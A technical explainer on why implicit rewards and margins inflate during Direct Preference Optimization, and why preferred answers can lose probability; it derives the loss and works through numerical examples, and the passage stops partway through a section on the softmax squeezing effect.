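# Why implicit rewards inflate in direct preference optimization, and what the inflation shows

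## How preference training gives a language model an implicit reward

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on judgments about which of two answers is better. Each training example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. DPO belongs to a family of direct preference methods, which learn from such pairs without first fitting a separate model to score answers. IPO and SLiC, two other members of the family, apply different loss functions to the same kind of data. (*Direct alignment algorithms* is another name for the family, used for instance in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).)

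*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), by Rafael Rafailov, Archit Sharma, Eric Mitchell and colleagues, introduced the method with the subtitle "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". This is close to literally true, because the change in an answer's probability from before preference training to after it works as a score for that answer, called its implicit reward. Reward inflation occurs when the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers grows during training far beyond anything the preference data support. The preferred answer itself often becomes less probable as the gap grows.

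### Where developers use it now

Developers train most current language models in stages. They pre-train the model on a large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate good answers. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for the good ones. DPO usually comes between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes this order for a 16-billion-parameter open model from the chip maker AMD. *Limite 1B* (Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues, 2026) describes a small mathematics model that had a short DPO stage before reinforcement learning, with 140 updates of 128 pairs each.

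DPO's place in the training sequence varies. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) describes an online version that comes last, after reinforcement learning. The model writes new answers, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains on the result. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that a small amount of DPO reduced how often a model tried to call tools it did not have. OpenAI offers DPO to customers through its fine-tuning interface, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used on GPT-4.1 mini.

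Preference training began mainly as a way to align models with human values and tastes, but the Allen Institute for AI, in *Olmo 3* (2025), uses it to teach reasoning that supervised fine-tuning alone no longer improves. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the Olmo 3 pairs combine a preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with a rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Prignano and colleagues used pairs built the same way. Nobody compared the two answers in each pair, so the label records only which model wrote which. The mathematics below treats labels as evidence about how strongly a judge prefers one answer, but labels assigned this way contain no information about strength.

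### From log-probabilities to preferences

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, and all logarithms are natural. Every term is zero or negative, so whole answers have very low log-probabilities even when they are typical of the model's output. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 30%, has a log-probability of about −241.

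Supervised fine-tuning raises this sum for a collection of good answers. *Select and Improve* (2026) writes the objective in this form, which is equivalent to minimizing the usual token-by-token cross-entropy. The sum usually runs only over the answer's tokens, not the prompt's, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes. Because the objective contains no bad answers, a model can learn from it what to imitate but gets no direct information about what to avoid.

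Preference pairs supply that, and the standard way to turn them into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

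where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores counts. Add 100 to both and the prediction stays the same, so no quantity of comparisons can fix the overall level. The difference itself is a log-odds, which gives it a scale: 0 means an even split, 1.1 means that 75% of judgments favor the first answer, 2.2 means 90%, and 4.6 means 99%.

Classic reinforcement learning from human feedback uses this model in two steps. Developers first train an explicit reward model, a network that outputs a score for each answer, by choosing the scores that make the recorded preferences most probable. They then train the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from where it started:

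$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that the model writes. It measures how far the model is from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy that developers usually take after supervised fine-tuning. Without this penalty, the model could drift toward strange text that the reward model overrates. Training this way takes a lot of memory and is hard to tune. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once, compared with two for DPO.

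### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the same objective and solves it on paper. Fix a prompt, write the KL divergence out as an average, and divide everything by $-\beta$, which turns the maximization into a minimization:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

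where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition the quantity to minimize becomes $\mathrm{KL}[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*] - \log Z(x)$. The second part does not depend on $\pi$. The first part is never negative, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy: take each answer's probability under the reference model, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale.

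Nobody can compute this directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The intractable term depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a preference probability made entirely of quantities that the two models can output. Replace the unknown optimum $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, and choose the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. That gives the DPO loss:

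$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w) - \beta\,\Delta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is the distance that training has moved an answer's log-probability from its value under the reference model.

Direct preference optimization trains the model by ordinary gradient descent on a fixed set of preference pairs. It doesn't require fitting a reward model or generating answers during training.

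The algebra is exact, but the equivalence with the original objective holds only in an idealized problem, where preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are enough comparisons to determine the reward differences. A real training set has a finite number of pairs, typically with one label each. The loss on such a pair has no finite optimum, and it contains no measured reward that would keep the margin to a reasonable size.

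### What beta does

In the objective, $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. In the loss, it sets how much reward a given change in log-probability produces. Suppose 90% of judges favor one answer, so that the right reward difference is 2.2. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the model has to raise the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's by a factor of 81, compared with the reference. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the factor is about 3.5 billion, though spread over a few hundred tokens this amounts to a small change at each. A lower $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference, which is how *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the setting.

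*Direct Preference Optimization* used a default $\beta$ of 0.1, and 0.5 for summarizing Reddit posts. The experiments in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* used values from 0.05 to 2. Prignano and colleagues set $\beta$ to 5, but they average the log-ratios over an answer's tokens instead of adding them up as standard DPO does, to keep length from skewing the preference signal. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, 5 times the average is 0.005 times the sum. Reward values from two training runs are comparable only if both use the same $\beta$ and the same way of combining tokens.

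### Implicit reward, margin and inflation

The implicit reward of an answer is the part of the solved-for reward that survives the cancellation:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

An answer's implicit reward is zero when the trained model gives it the same probability as the reference model does, positive when the probability is higher, and negative when it is lower. A negative reward does not by itself mean that the answer is bad. Training normally starts from the reference model, so every answer's implicit reward is zero at first.

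The implicit reward is a sum over tokens because log-probabilities add up over tokens, and the reward for each token can be informative. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) planted two mistakes in a summary of a post about a job offer, changing the $38,000 salary to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The trained model's token-level rewards singled out the false details and were nearly unchanged for the rest of the summary. This is a qualitative example, but it suggests that DPO can learn which parts of an answer make it worse from labels on whole answers.

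The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected answer. It is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the loss, so the loss depends on a pair only through its margin. Reward inflation is growth in the margin, and in the absolute size of the implicit rewards, beyond what the preference evidence supports. If nine judges in ten favor an answer, the evidence supports a margin of about 2.2, and a model with a margin of 12 has inflated it. A single label per pair doesn't determine the right margin exactly, so inflation is much easier to recognize when it is extreme than when it is slight.

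The margin can inflate without the preferred answer's reward going up. It is the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's, so it grows whenever the rejected answer's reward falls faster than the preferred answer's, even if both rewards are negative and falling.

For example, Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trained GPT-2 Medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019, on 100 pairs from Anthropic's collection of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. They ran 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded the average log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers. The reward columns in the table are our illustration, calculated from their figures with $\beta$ set to 0.1 and epoch 1 as the reference, although the true reference was the checkpoint before any preference training.

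| Epoch | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Reward, preferred | Reward, rejected | Margin | Implied preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | −3.3 | −7.6 | 4.2 | 98.6% |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | −6.1 | −17.8 | 11.7 | 99.999% |

Between the first epoch and the last, the preferred answers lost 61.1 units of log-probability and the rejected answers lost 178.0. Multiplying by 0.1 gives rewards of about −6.1 and −17.8, and a margin of 11.7. (The raw log-probability gap at epoch 1 is also 11.7, by coincidence.) Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of that size means that a judge would pick the rejected answer about once in 120,000 comparisons, a rate that one hundred pairs are too few to establish. The typical preferred answer, which the model was supposed to learn from, had also become less probable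 by a factor of more than $10^{26}$.

The size of these rewards depends on $\beta$, but both are negative whatever its value. The final margin would be 1.2 at $\beta = 0.01$, a modest 76% preference, and 58 at $\beta = 0.5$. These figures are averages, and individual pairs may look quite different.

Training for a thousand epochs on 100 pairs is extreme. Prignano and colleagues trained for one epoch, and the GPT-4.1 mini experiments used three, so the magnitudes in the table don't show what to expect in ordinary practice. But the rewards moved in the same direction when Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. After supervised fine-tuning, DPO lowered the rewards of both preferred and rejected answers and widened the margin between them.

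They also offered a reason. Averaged over answers that the reference model itself would write, the implicit reward works out to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big]$$

which is zero at the start and negative as soon as the two models differ. Any movement away from the reference model, good or bad, lowers the average reward of the reference model's typical answers. Developers often fine-tune on the preferred answers before running DPO, and this makes those answers typical of the reference model, so their rewards should be expected to fall. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning, the rewards of the preferred answers stayed above zero.

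That explains at most part of the pattern. The identity concerns an average over everything the reference model might write, so the preferred answers in a particular dataset could still gain probability while others lose it. Sasaki and Sato used the released GPT-2 Medium as both starting point and reference, without first fine-tuning it on the preferred answers, and those answers still lost probability.

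## Why the loss neither caps the margin nor protects the preferred answer

The margins of Sasaki and Sato's GPT-2 model grew for a thousand epochs while its preferred answers became less and less probable. This can happen even when the optimization works correctly, because the DPO loss depends on a pair only through its margin. If every label on a pair favors the same answer, a larger margin always means a lower loss. Because the margin is a difference in implicit rewards, the loss doesn't change when both answers' probabilities fall by the same factor.

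### The best margin for one pair

Suppose ten judges compare the same two answers and eight of them favor the first. Write $p$ for the share of judgments in the first answer's favor and $m$ for its margin over the second. The average loss over the ten judgments is

$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$$

and its slope is $\sigma(m) - p$. The slope is negative while the model's implied preference is below 80% and positive above it, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = p$:

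$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{0.8}{0.2} \approx 1.39$$

Beyond that point, the two dissenting judgments add more to the loss than the other eight take away.

When a pair has a single label, or ten judges who all agree, $p$ is 1 and the dissenting term disappears. The slope of the loss becomes $\sigma(m) - 1$, which is negative at every finite margin. The loss is therefore lower at a margin of 50 than at a margin of 5, and no finite margin minimizes it.

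*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that the ordinary DPO objective uses the direction of a preference but not its strength. If 80% of judges would favor an answer, one judge's label will mark the worse answer as preferred 20% of the time, and the best margin is infinite whichever answer is marked. Collecting more labels per pair helps only slowly, because the best margin is still infinite when the judges are unanimous, which happens on 52% of such pairs with three judges and about 11% with ten.

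A decomposition by Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, makes the missing ceiling easier to see. They split the DPO loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a part that does not. For one pair, the split is

$$L(m) = -\left(p - \tfrac12\right)m \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big[\tfrac12 \,\|\, \sigma(m)\big] \;+\; \log 2$$

where the KL divergence compares a fair coin with a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(m)$. The first term pushes the margin up with a constant force of $p - \tfrac12$. The second pulls it back toward zero with a force of $\sigma(m) - \tfrac12$, which grows with the margin but always stays below ½. When eight judgments in ten agree, the push is 0.3, and the pull matches it at a margin of 1.39. With a single label the push is ½, and the pull never catches up.

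### How the gradient shrinks

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which for a pair with one label is

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket is the direction that raises the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's. The factor $\sigma(-m)$, which equals the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label, sets how strongly the pair pushes the model in that direction.

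| Margin | Implied preference | Loss | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.223 | 0.2 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 11.7 | 99.999% | 0.000008 | 0.000008 |

Once the margin is large, each further unit divides the weight by about 2.7. If the margin grew at a rate proportional to the weight, it would grow like the logarithm of the number of updates, so ten times as much training would add about 2.3. This growth is slow but has no upper limit. The slowdown may be weaker in practice because Adam and its variants, the usual optimizers for language models, divide each step by the recent size of the gradients. This partly cancels a general decline in gradient size.

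### From one pair to a training set

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to a whole set of preference pairs. It leaves out prompts and assumes that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate free parameter for each answer. Training can then widen one margin without affecting any other.

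Their Proposition 1 states that, under these assumptions, every global minimizer of the DPO loss satisfies

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} \to \infty$$

for every pair and for any $\beta$ above zero. The proof is short. Because the margins are independent, minimizing the total loss means minimizing each pair's loss separately, and a pair's loss approaches zero only as its margin goes to infinity. (The "minimizer" is a limit. A model with finite parameters can get closer to it but never arrive.)

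Corollary 1 describes the models at this limit, also assuming that the reference model gives every answer a probability strictly between zero and one. A model then minimizes the loss exactly when it puts all of its probability on answers that never appear as rejected and gives every preferred answer a probability above zero. A model could therefore minimize the loss while giving each preferred answer a probability of one in a trillion and putting the rest on text found nowhere in the training set.

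Fisch and colleagues trace the argument to Azar and colleagues, who introduced IPO. Azar's group pointed out that if one answer always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model makes the gap between their rewards infinite, and the optimal policy then gives the losing answer zero probability, however strong the KL penalty is.

### Why beta does not set a limit

In the original objective, a larger $\beta$ keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference model, but only while rewards are finite. If the inferred reward difference is infinite, dividing it by $\beta$ leaves it infinite. Fisch and colleagues conclude that $\beta$ can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but cannot change where training ends up.

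This holds for one-sided labels. With mixed labels, the loss is lowest at a finite margin, and $\beta$ does affect where training ends up, because it sets how much the probabilities must change to reach that margin.

A higher $\beta$ makes learning faster at first but slower once the margin has grown. At the start of training, the gradient's coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is 0.25 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and only 0.05 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Once the preferred answer has gained 50 units of log-probability on the rejected one, the margin is 25 at the higher setting and 5 at the lower, and the coefficient at the higher setting is about a hundred million times smaller. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise says that with a small $\beta$, updates remain active over a wider range of examples.

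A high $\beta$ can therefore slow the policy's drift from the reference model in a real training run with a limited number of updates, even though the optimum is still at infinity. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* support this, since the final KL divergence clearly depended on $\beta$ across seven values of $\beta$ and three model sizes.

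### How far this carries over to real networks

Language models share parameters across answers, so an update that raises the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of many others, and an update for one pair can work against another pair. The assumptions behind Proposition 1 are therefore false for any real model, and it matters whether the conclusion depends on them.

Margins can grow without limit even without separate parameters. *Mind the Gap* (2026) considers a finite set of comparisons that a model can strictly separate, meaning that some setting of its parameters scores every preferred answer above its rejected partner by at least a fixed amount. Multiplying all the scores by a large enough factor then takes every margin past any threshold. The theorem gives each whole answer a single score, which simplifies a model that works token by token. *Mind the Gap* presents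 this result as a point in DPO's favor, because a model that widens its margins this way ranks every training pair correctly. In Proposition 1, the same unlimited growth leads to a degenerate model. Which reading is more useful depends on whether the model is meant to rank answers or generate text.

Separation becomes impossible when the model has to treat similar pairs alike and their labels disagree. Suppose a model can distinguish answers only by whether they cite a source. In a dataset of ten thousand pairs, each labeled once, the answer with a source wins 80% of the time. The model's best margin is 1.39, as with the ten judges, because the pairs act as repeated judgments of a single question. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows more generally that if labels follow a true Bradley-Terry reward that the model cannot fully express, minimizing the DPO loss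 selects the closest reward it can express, where closeness is measured with more weight on comparisons that occur more often in the data. Sharing parameters can thus keep margins finite, but their values then depend on which comparisons the dataset contains.

Large language models are probably closer to the separable case. Fisch and colleagues point out that typical datasets have one label per pair, or a few at most, while the models have billions of parameters, far more than there are pairs. Such a model can memorize labels, particularly when it is trained on each pair many times. It has much less opportunity to do so in a single pass, which uses each pair only once.

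Margins can also grow without memorization. In the Olmo 3 pairs that set a strong model's answer against a weak model's, the strong model's answer is always the preferred one. A network that learns to recognize the weak model's writing can therefore separate nearly every pair with one shared feature, and minimizing the loss will keep increasing that feature's weight.

Training always stops before the margins reach their infinite optimum, and the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of updates determine how far they move toward it. Stopping early limits the growth, but no single stopping point suits every pair. Fisch and colleagues found that, in a simplified language model that ignores word order, the preferred answer loses probability fastest when it closely resembles the rejected one. A run short enough to avoid this drop may leave the model undertrained on pairs whose answers are very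 different.

### Whether DPO still solves the original problem

DPO is appealing because it is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and an infinite optimum is consistent with that equivalence. RLHF fits its explicit reward model with the same loss on the same labels, so one-sided labels make the best reward difference infinite there too. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the two methods arrive at the same policy if both use the reward that makes the labels most probable and apply the same KL penalty.

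In the idealized problem, then, the margin has no upper limit in either RLHF or DPO, because both fit Bradley-Terry scores to sparse labels. In practice, RLHF trains the reward model in a separate stage, where developers can regularize it or stop its training early. The reward model then gives every answer a finite score before the language model trains on any of them. DPO fits the reward and changes the policy in the same step.

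Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs a further condition. They work with the log-probability gap between the two answers, $\delta = \log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \log\pi(y_l \mid x)$. If the true reward difference is $\Delta r$, the policy that is optimal for RLHF has the gap

$$\delta^* = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

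The quantity $\delta^*$ can be negative. If the reference model strongly favors the rejected answer, the KL penalty may outweigh the reward, and the optimal policy will still give the rejected answer the higher probability. Their Theorem 3.5 states that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if $\delta^*$ is positive for every pair in the data. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with $\beta$ at 0.1, this condition failed on 45.5% of pairs.

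The "only if" is doubtful, because whether the DPO and RLHF optima coincide depends on the mix of labels. To show that the methods diverge when the condition fails, the proof relies on the fact that widening the gap slightly from the RLHF optimum lowers the DPO loss. But with one-sided labels, widening the gap lowers the DPO loss on every pair, including those that meet the condition. The other half of the proof avoids this by using the true preference probabilities instead of one-sided labels, and with those probabilities the condition makes no difference. Suppose 80% of judges favor an answer, $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is −20. RLHF's optimal gap is −20 + 13.9, or −6.1, and DPO trained on labels in an 80:20 ratio has the same optimal gap. Yang and colleagues note in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO works whatever the sign of $\delta^*$.

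The 45.5% may also partly reflect answer length. The average value of $\Delta r/\beta$ was 0.20, while $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ had a standard deviation of 46.69 across pairs. The reward term was so small by comparison that the condition depended almost entirely on which answer had the higher total log-probability under the reference model. Every extra token lowers that total, so a preferred answer can fall on the wrong side just by being longer.

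Yang and colleagues are more convincing when they stress that DPO measures progress relative to the reference model. For a pair with $\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ at −46.7, one standard deviation below zero, and $\beta$ at 0.1, the margin has to reach 4.67 before the preferred answer becomes as probable as the rejected one. At that point the implied preference is already 99%, and the pair's gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to less than 0.01. A pair can therefore have an inflated margin while the model still gives the rejected answer the higher probability.

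They produced this situation deliberately by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then running DPO on the remaining pairs. The share of pairs whose gap had improved but was still negative rose early in training and later declined, though for many pairs the gap stopped improving just below zero. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of a baseline model, the resulting models had length-adjusted win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Without a DPO run from an uncorrupted reference model scored by the same judge, it is unclear how much the bad reference lowered these win rates.

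### Why the preferred answer has no floor

A wide gap between two answers does not determine how probable either of them is. The table compares four models on a prompt with a single training pair, with $\beta$ set to 0.1. "Everything else" means all the other answers a model could give.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Everything else | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0 | 0.693 |
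| A | 50% | 0.005% | about 50% | 0.92 | 0.335 |
| B | 0.1% | 0.00001% | about 99.9% | 0.92 | 0.335 |
| C | 0.1% | 0.0000001% | about 99.9% | 1.38 | 0.224 |

Models A and B have identical losses because both make the preferred answer 10,000 times as probable as the rejected one, yet most people would say that A has learned the preference and B has lost the ability to answer. Model C, like B, almost never gives the preferred answer, but it has the lowest loss in the table.

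*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* describes this freedom with linear algebra, adapting an earlier proof by Hejna and colleagues. Let $d$ be a vector whose entries are the values of $\log\pi_\theta - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for every possible combination of prompt and answer. Each training pair is a row with +1 in the position of the preferred answer, −1 in the position of the rejected answer and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the row by $d$ and then by $\beta$ gives the pair's margin. If $Q$ is the matrix of all such rows, the loss depends on the model only through $Qd$, so adding any vector $u$ with $Qu = 0$ to $d$ changes no margin. These vectors make up the null space of $Q$, which is very large because possible answers far outnumber training pairs.

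By the proposition, the loss has infinitely many minima that put probability on unseen answers if the null space contains a nonzero vector that involves only answers from the training data, and every prompt has at least one possible answer outside the data. We can construct one by starting from a minimum and adding a null-space vector that lowers the log-probability of some training answers. The margins stay the same, but the probabilities no longer add up to one. Giving the missing probability to an unseen answer restores the total without changing any margin, because that answer appears in no pair.

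The accompanying example has one prompt and three answers. The data contain two conflicting labels, $y_1 \succ y_2$ and $y_2 \succ y_1$, and nobody has compared $y_3$ with anything. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the loss is lowest when the margin is zero, and every model that also gives them equal probability achieves this. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) are one solution. *Scaling Laws* also lists (0, 0, 1), which puts all the probability on the unjudged answer. This is a solution only as a limit, because the margin would require the logarithm of zero, which is undefined. But $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon, 1-2\varepsilon)$ attains the minimum for arbitrarily small positive $\varepsilon$.

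*Scaling Laws* describes the first condition as the harder one to satisfy and offers conflicting labels as a way to do it. But a single pair without conflicting labels already satisfies it, because the row for $y_1 \succ y_2$ is $(1, -1, 0)$, and multiplying it by $u = (-1, -1, 0)$ gives zero. Conflicting labels make the best margin finite, so the loss has a minimum. Without them the best margin is infinite, and at every finite margin the model can still move probability from both answers to unseen text without changing the loss.

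### Likelihood underdetermination

Guo and colleagues call this freedom likelihood underdetermination: shift the log-probabilities of both answers by the same amount and the loss stays the same. They trace it to the part of the loss that does not use preference labels. For a single prompt, with answers drawn from a distribution $\mu$, the DPO loss has the same gradient as

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\mu}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\tfrac12\,\|\,\sigma(\hat r(y_1)-\hat r(y_2))\big]$$

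Here $s(y)$ is the probability that $y$ beats a randomly drawn alternative, minus ½. The first term raises the implicit rewards of answers that usually win and lowers those of answers that usually lose. The second term is a regularizer that pulls every pair of implicit rewards together.

The scores $s(y)$ average to zero, so the first term does not change when all the labeled answers shift together. If $\mu$ gives every possible answer some probability, the regularizer compares labeled answers with unlabeled ones and penalizes moving all the labeled answers down relative to the rest. But ordinary DPO estimates the regularizer from the labeled pairs alone, so a shift that both members of a pair share cancels and is not penalized.

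Guo and colleagues prove that, if an optimal solution exists, restoring the full regularizer gives every unlabeled or tied answer the same ratio $\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, equal to some constant $C$. Answers with a positive score have a ratio above $C$, and answers with a negative score have a ratio below it. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the positive-score answers as a group must become more probable than they were under the reference model, which ordinary DPO does not guarantee. Nobody can compute the full regularizer over every possible answer, so their practical method approximates it by treating all unlabeled answers as one.

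Underdetermination explains why the loss does not prevent the probabilities of both answers from falling, but they could equally well rise together without changing the loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the starting point determines the direction. After pre-training and fine-tuning, both answers are far more probable than meaningless text, so the general forgetting that comes with further training is likely to lower their probabilities. Once the gap between them is wide, hardly any gradient is left to raise them again. This explanation is plausible, but it does not follow from the mathematics of the loss.

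### Whether the preferred answer should fall anyway

Rafailov and colleagues argue that the reward for preferred answers should be expected to fall in the usual setup. By their KL identity, any movement away from the reference model lowers the average reward of the reference model's typical answers, and prior fine-tuning makes the preferred answers typical. On this view, the fall only measures how far the model has moved, and a model has to move to improve.

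*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compared the average implicit reward of held-out preferred answers with the quality of the model's summaries, as judged by GPT-4. As this reward fell, meaning that the preferred answers became less probable, the summaries' win rates first rose and then, past a certain point, fell.

Even a perfect solution to the original objective can make a preferred answer less probable, because "preferred" means only that the answer was chosen over one other answer. Suppose the reference model gives each of three answers a probability of one third, their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The optimal policy gives them probabilities of 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%. The middle answer is preferred to the worst one in 73% of comparisons, yet its probability falls from 33% to 12% because a better answer is available.

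The KL argument is weaker as an explanation of displacement in general. The identity behind it holds for any trained model that differs from the reference, including models B and C in the table above, so it cannot be used to distinguish a healthy fall from a harmful one. It also doesn't explain where the lost probability goes. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that DPO in this setup lowers the likelihood of all the data "in favor of extrapolated responses", and that this could cause overfitting. The argument also depends on how closely the preferred answers match the reference model's own writing. Fine-tuning brings them closer, but answers written by people or by other models may still be unusual for the reference model.

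Fine-tuning on the preferred answers isn't necessary for displacement either, as Sasaki and Sato's GPT-2 run shows. Fisch and colleagues analyzed a simplified model that starts with equal probabilities for all words and no fine-tuning, and found that DPO steadily lowers an upper bound on the preferred answer's probability. Prior fine-tuning makes a fall in that probability more likely, but when there has been none, the fall must come from how each update changes the probabilities of both answers.

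## How training updates lower the probability of preferred answers

For each training pair, a DPO update pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with equal weights that shrink as the margin grows. The preferred answer can still lose probability because each push also changes the probability of other text, and the push against the rejected answer can lower the preferred answer's probability too.

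At each position in an answer, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, $z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. A gradient step that increases the log-probability of token $y$ raises its logit in proportion to $1 - p_y$ and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to its probability $p_i$. A step that decreases the log-probability of $y$ lowers its logit and raises all the others, in the same proportions.

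An upward push fades as the token approaches certainty, because $1 - p_y$ approaches zero. Leaving aside the pair's weight, a downward push keeps getting stronger as the token gets rarer, even once the model would almost never write it.

### The squeezing effect

Suppose a model is completing "The weather today is" and has only four possible next tokens. The table shows its probabilities before training and after three different updates, each with a step size of 1. Training can change each logit independently.

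| Token | Start | Push "grey" down | Push "grey" down and "warm" up | Push "sunny" down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.90 | 0.957 | 0.821 | 0.886 |
| warm | 0.06 | 0.028 | 0.149 | 0.069 |
| mild | 0.03 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.034 |
| grey | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.011 |

Pushing "grey" down lowers its logit by 0.99. It also raises the logit of "sunny" by 0.90 and those of the other two answers by 0.06 and 0.03. After the softmax, "sunny" gains 5.7 percentage points. Only 0.8 of those points come from "grey". The rest come from "warm" and "mild", which lose more than half of their probability although the update does not target them.

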